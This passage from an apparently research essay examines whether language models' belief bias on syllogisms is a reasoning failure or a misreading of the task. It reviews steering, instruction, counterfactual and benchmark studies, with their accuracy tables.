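Adding a plausibility vector can turn "invalid" into "valid", but this shows only that the direction can steer the verdict. To test whether models use it, researchers could exchange natural plausibility values between two arguments with the same form:

> All cats are fish. All fish are mammals. So all cats are mammals.

> All cats are fish. All fish are birds. So all cats are birds.

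Both arguments are valid and all four premises are false, but only the first conclusion is true. If a model accepts the first argument more often, researchers can apply the gap-closure formula, using the share of "valid" verdicts in place of in-context answers. They would also need a matching set of invalid arguments.

If the model conflates truth with validity, exchanging the conclusion's plausibility should narrow the gap in both sets. If a memorised fact has replaced a premise, the exchange should have little effect, because it wouldn't restore the premise.

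Researchers could calculate the direction from arguments that the model calls valid whether or not the conclusion is believable, so that it doesn't include the difference between "valid" and "invalid" verdicts. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) has a useful prompt design, in which models answer "1" or "2" instead of "valid" or "invalid" and each combination of validity and affirmative or negative conclusion has 2,680 items. A set balanced in the same way for validity and plausibility would keep those two properties separate.

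The mathematics experiment in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* comes close to this test, because the two solutions in each exchange differed only in their final answer. But the researchers copied whole activations, so the result can't identify a direction that carries the influence. Maraia and colleagues pair ordinary syllogisms with abstract versions, but they insert activations predicted by a trained component rather than activations from an actual run of the model.

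A syllogism version of the experiment should also exchange plausibility values at more than the last position. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) changed models' verdicts on syllogisms with a learned prefix, then tried to undo the change by restoring the original activations. Restoring them at every position of the prompt undid 74% to 82% of the change. Restoring them only at the last position, where the model answers, undid 43% in Qwen3-8B and almost nothing in the other two models. If exchanging plausibility values at that position had no effect, the model might still be using plausibility elsewhere in the prompt.

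## Is belief bias a reasoning failure or a reading of the task?

A model that rejects a valid argument with a false conclusion may have reasoned badly, or it may have answered a different question, such as whether the conclusion is true. Instructions can change which question a model answers. In a task about users' beliefs, one sentence telling models not to check facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81%. But 11 models told to ignore factual truth still accepted only 68% of valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions, compared with 96% of those with believable ones. Belief bias also includes accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions, which is harder to explain as a reading of the task.

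### Two explanations for the same answer

One view is that the model understands the task and fails at it. The task is to say what follows from the premises, and the model does this correctly when the conclusion is believable. Its verdict changes when only the nouns are changed, although the form of the argument is the same. Someone using a model to check what follows from a contract's clauses needs an answer based on those clauses, however odd they are, so a model that answers from general knowledge has made a mistake.

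The other view is that the model's answer reflects a sensible reading of an unusual question. Outside logic classes, people rarely ask what follows from premises that everyone knows to be false. "Does this follow?" usually means something like "Should I believe this?", and a premise such as "all mammals are fish" looks like an error or a trick. Developers also train models to give truthful answers. On this view, rejecting the argument is the right answer to a reasonable question, though not the one the researcher meant to ask.

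The psychologist Mary Henle made a similar case about people in *On the Relation Between Logic and Thinking* (1962). She gave graduate students arguments written as everyday stories and asked them whether the conclusions followed and why. Some students discussed only whether the statements were true or sensible, which Henle called a failure to accept the logical task. Others left out a premise, changed its meaning or added one of their own. Henle argued that many of them had reasoned correctly from the material as they understood it.

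Only the first of these errors concerns the task itself. Leaving out a premise is closer to the override version of the hypothesis, and adding one might lead a reader to accept the invalid argument about brown labradors. In the Plymouth experiments, stricter instructions hardly changed how often students accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions, which also limits how much Henle's explanation can account for.

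### How to tell them apart

If belief bias comes only from a sensible reading of an ambiguous task, explicitly telling the model to assume the premises are true should remove it. If the bias persists, ambiguity can't be the whole cause. Removing the bias this way would show that the model can do the task, but it wouldn't prove that ambiguity caused the bias, because the original question may already have been clear enough.

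Fictional framing gives the same instruction less directly. A story set on a planet where all dogs are fish gives the reader a reason to accept that premise. None of the studies discussed here compared the same syllogisms inside and outside a story, so the effect of this framing on models remains an open question.

A statement made with invented words, such as "all blargs are zimps", is neither true nor false in the real world, so the question of whether it is true no longer competes with the question of whether it follows from the premises. In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) replaced the nouns in syllogisms with random strings. Models were less accurate on these syllogisms than on believable ones, but more accurate than on unbelievable ones. Belief therefore seems to help models when it agrees with logic and mislead them when it doesn't. We would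 expect this order whether belief bias is a reasoning failure or a reading of the task, but the errors that remain with invented words can't come from a preference for real-world answers.

A model's written reasoning can show more directly which question it answered, though it may leave out something that influenced the answer.

### Checking facts instead of reporting beliefs

The clearest evidence that models answer the wrong question comes from an August 2026 study by Nguyen and Salim, *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*. They asked models "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", with the options "Yes", "No" and "Undeterminable". The correct answer is always "Yes", whether or not X is true. They tested ten open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3.5 families on 500 true and 500 false claims, using 18 ways of expressing a belief.

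With "I believe", average accuracy was 28 percentage points lower on false claims than on true ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember" and reversed with "I seriously doubt", where accuracy was 14 points higher on false claims. The reversal makes sense if the models were evaluating whether the claims were true, because doubting a false claim is justified.

Nguyen and Salim then had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, classify the reasoning in 9,000 answers. In 42.9% of them, the answering model checked whether the claim was true. On false claims, these answers were correct 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. In one example, the user supposed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B corrected both the pope and the religion, then answered "No" without considering what the user supposed.

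To test whether fact-checking caused the errors, the researchers added a sentence that required, permitted or ruled out fact-checking. The table shows average accuracy for "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain".

| Added instruction | False claims (%) | True claims (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3 | 86.2 |
| Check the facts | 37.2 | 84.4 |
| Fact-checking is optional | 56.8 | 87.1 |
| Your job is not to check facts | 80.7 | 94.5 |

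The last instruction reduced the gap from 38 points to 14. Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models have the ability but show "task confusion". "Do I believe that X?" is fairly clear when the user has just said "I believe that X". A model that answers whether X is true has therefore made a mistake, even if a reminder can prevent it, rather than chosen a sensible reading of an ambiguous question.

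The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because the correct answer is always "Yes". An instruction that made models more agreeable would raise accuracy on true and false claims alike. Nguyen and Salim moved "Yes" to different positions in the list of options, which rules out a preference for the first option but not for the word itself. Adding questions whose correct answer is "No" would solve this problem.

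They also looked for a cause inside the models. In nine of the ten models, attention to a false claim was significantly higher when the model answered incorrectly. Weakening this attention while Llama 3.1 8B wrote its answer raised its accuracy on false claims from 59% to 71%. Its accuracy at judging whether the same kind of claim was true fell only from 83% to 80%. None of the other nine models improved by more than about one point, and one got worse.

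This task is much closer to the capitals task than to a syllogism, because the user states the belief and the model only has to confirm it. A syllogism requires inference, so a model can identify the right question and still fail to work out the answer.

### Bias that survives a clear instruction

Joishy and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and early 2025 on six sets of reasoning problems. In their standard prompt, they asked the models to reason step by step and consider only logical validity, "regardless of whether the premises themselves are factually true". Even with this instruction, average accuracy on valid arguments was 72% when the conclusion agreed with world knowledge and 58% when it didn't.

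This 14-point average combines very different results. For four of the six sets, the researchers had no independent labels for whether a conclusion was true, so they used models' own judgements. In the other two, the gap is about 27 points for syllogisms and only 4 for CounterLogic, a new set of problems covering nine forms of argument.

The CounterLogic questions are also less explicit than the instruction suggests. Joishy and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite them in everyday language and leave out phrases such as "in this context". In one example, the premises are that if all cars are considered vehicles, then all aircraft should be classified as planes, and that some aircraft are not planes. The question is whether any cars aren't considered vehicles. The logical answer is "Yes", because the consequence is false, so the condition must be false too. A small DeepSeek model answered "No", which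 is correct for actual cars.

The syllogisms provide better evidence of failure. The next table shows the percentage of valid syllogisms that each model accepted with the standard prompt and with a remedy called Flag & Reason.

| Model | Standard, believable | Standard, unbelievable | Flag & Reason, believable | Flag & Reason, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.4 | 76.1 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
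| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.8 | 65.9 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.5 | 49.3 | 94.2 | 80.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.7 | 42.5 | 87.5 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.2 | 91.7 | 91.8 | 76.1 |
| o3-mini | 89.7 | 89.7 | 93.8 | 92.4 |

With the standard prompt, o3-mini, a reasoning model, showed no gap. Most of the other models showed one, although the prompt told them to disregard factual truth. An instruction to use only the document had made five other models repeat false statements almost every time, so reluctance to accept a false sentence is unlikely to fully explain the problem with syllogisms.

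Flag & Reason splits the task into two turns. The researchers first ask the model whether the conclusion is factually correct, then ask the usual question about logic in the same conversation. This halved the average gap across all six sets, from 14 to 7 points, and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. On the syllogisms, the gap fell from 27 to 11 points. Putting both steps into a single prompt brought no improvement.

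Joishy and colleagues interpret the original errors as a failure to suppress stored knowledge, and they take the first step to help the model set that knowledge aside. Some of the models' explanations fit this interpretation, since they acknowledge the premises and then appeal to what "we know". But the remedy could also work by clarifying the task. If the first question is about whether the conclusion is true, the second is more likely to be about something else. This explanation would still have to account for why the two questions must come in separate turns.

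The contrast between the questions can also make a model overcorrect. On LogicBench, one of the sets without independent labels, Llama 3.1 8B originally accepted 62.5% of valid arguments with conclusions labelled true and 57.9% of those with conclusions labelled false. After flagging, it accepted 42.7% and 87.6% respectively, and its overall accuracy fell from 66.2% to 63.3%. Reversals like this lower the average gap without making a model more logical. GPT-4o's result on syllogisms is much more convincing, because its accuracy on the whole set rose from 86.8% to 99.7%.

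### Supposing one fact and keeping the others

A false premise can also be part of a question that requires world knowledge. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, give this example:

> If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?

To answer "Italy", the model has to recall that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and combine this with the premise that Paris is in Italy, instead of the stored fact that Paris is in France. If it ignores the premise, it will answer "France".

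Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on yes-or-no questions about causes. For example, a prompt might state that excessive rain causes deserts to expand and ask whether excessive rain promotes cactus growth. Both models were at least 90% accurate when the premise agreed with their stored knowledge. Accuracy was between 60% and 75% when the premise added something new, and close to the 50% expected from guessing when it contradicted that knowledge.

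Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of the task. The standard prompt began with "Assume that" but ended with "Feel free to extrapolate beyond the given context." A person who knows that too much water kills cacti could defend the answer "No". The step-by-step prompt didn't include the sentence about extrapolating, and GPT-4o still did little better than chance, so that sentence can't be the main cause of the errors.

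Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 examples raised accuracy to about 90% on new information but barely helped with contradictions. To find out why such training is difficult, the researchers built small transformers from scratch. They trained them on an invented network of facts until the models could combine two facts they had never seen together. Then they fine-tuned the models on equal numbers of three kinds of question. Their own examples show what each kind requires:

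| Question | Correct answer | Answer from repeating the place in the premise |
|---|---|---|
| If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? | Italy | Italy |
| If Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak there? | Spanish | Spain |
| If New York were in Canada, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? | France | Canada |

The models quickly learned to repeat the last item in the premise, which is always correct for the first kind of question. They never became reliable on the third kind, where the premise is irrelevant, although these questions made up a third of the training examples. They could combine a premise with stored facts but hadn't learned when the premise mattered.

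When Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write out the intermediate steps of ordinary questions, it reached 100% accuracy, so the problem was not simply that fine-tuning had erased the original facts. When they mixed counterfactual examples into the original training, accuracy approached 100% even on the hardest kind. Transformers can therefore learn this skill, but fine-tuning at the end encouraged a shortcut.

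These small models were not trained for conversation or factual accuracy, so a preference for truthful answers can't explain their errors. But the small models relied too much on the premise, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-5 relied on it too little. Yamin and colleagues suspect that training for factual accuracy causes this difference, but they did not test that explanation.

Answering counterfactual questions is also a different skill from judging validity. A counterfactual question requires facts from outside the prompt and often leaves open which ones still hold. If Paris were in Spain, for instance, its residents might still speak French. Judging validity requires ignoring all outside facts, so a model could be good at one task and bad at the other.

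### Correct labels with wrong verdicts

If a model correctly states what a piece of evidence implies but then gives a verdict that contradicts it, the error does not come from misunderstanding the evidence. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, report errors that seem to fit this description. Their August 2026 benchmark generates conversations about rules that have exceptions. A conversation might state that tools are generally made of titanium and that a "zibber" is a tool, which supports the conclusion that the zibber is made of titanium. A later message might add that the zibber is an exception.

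After each update, the model says whether the conclusion holds ("yes", "no" or "unknown"). In the part of the benchmark about default rules, it also says whether the update strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect. When a model had previously answered "yes" and the update should have weakened the conclusion, the results were as follows:

| Model | Recognised the update as weakening (%) | Gave the correct verdict (%) |
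|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.4 | 20.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.1 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3-32B with extended thinking | 70.8 | 87.3 |

However, the models gave their verdict before they labelled the update, and this order affects the labels. When Sadhu and colleagues reversed the order for six models, the share of weakening updates that Gemma 4 31B recognised fell from 97.0% to 26.4%, and Qwen3-32B's share fell from 80.3% to 41.4%. The researchers conclude that much of the apparent understanding came from having answered the first question. The bias towards keeping an earlier "yes" was about the same in Gemma 4 31B and larger in the other five models. The researchers did not run the reversed version on GPT-5-mini or Llama 3.1 70B, which have the largest discrepancies in the table.

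The two answers may not always contradict each other either, since evidence can weaken a conclusion without refuting it. Sadhu and colleagues describe the models as still answering "yes", but GPT-5-mini kept its first answer to the end in only 2% of the default-rule cases where the correct answer changed. Some of its wrong verdicts may therefore have been "unknown", which is compatible with "weakening". It also gave the correct verdict after 99.7% of weakening updates in the benchmark's section on inherited properties. A general inability to revise conclusions can't explain that difference, but the model may have a different understanding of when an exception makes a conclusion false.

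The names are invented, so the models have no memorised facts about zibbers and are instead sticking to their own previous verdict. The benchmark therefore shows that models can fail to update on evidence in the prompt even when it doesn't conflict with parametric knowledge, but it reveals little about belief bias itself.

### Can accepting an invalid argument be a matter of reading?

The reading explanation works better for valid arguments with false conclusions than for invalid arguments with true premises and true conclusions. The table gives the correct answers to four questions a model might be answering.

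| Question | Valid, false conclusion | Invalid, true premises and conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | Yes | No |
| Is the argument sound? | No | No |
| Is the conclusion true? | No | Yes |
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises and common knowledge? | Unclear | Yes |

Soundness is the most natural alternative to validity, but it can explain only the first kind of error, because a model that checked for soundness would still reject the argument about brown labradors. Qwen3-14B's direct answers roughly fit this reading, since belief affected its verdicts on valid arguments much more than on invalid ones, but the override version predicts the same pattern. A clear instruction to ignore factual truth could help distinguish the two explanations. It should correct a misreading but would not necessarily restore a premise that memory had displaced.

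A model that judges only whether the conclusion is true will make both kinds of error. But doing so makes the premises irrelevant, so it is hardly a sensible reading of "Does this follow?". Nguyen and Salim's results show that models make this kind of substitution in a simpler task. In a syllogism, it would conflate truth with validity, which is still an error even if it comes from misreading the task.

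The last question is more reasonable because everyday arguments leave out premises that everyone knows, and readers supply them, as they might in the example of the brown labradors. Accepting an invalid argument can therefore result from how the task is interpreted if the prompt doesn't exclude outside knowledge. If the prompt says to use only the stated premises, accepting the argument is an error.

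The instruction experiments on models don't yet show how often this happens. Joishy and colleagues report the gap only for valid arguments, and Nguyen and Salim's task involves no arguments. A better experiment would use all four combinations of validity and believability and vary only the instructions. In the first version, researchers would ask whether the argument is valid. In the second, they would explain that validity doesn't depend on truth, and in the third, they would also forbid outside knowledge. They could then sort the models' written reasoning by the question it answers. If a model states the right question, adds no premises and still accepts an invalid argument, a different reading of the task can't explain the error.
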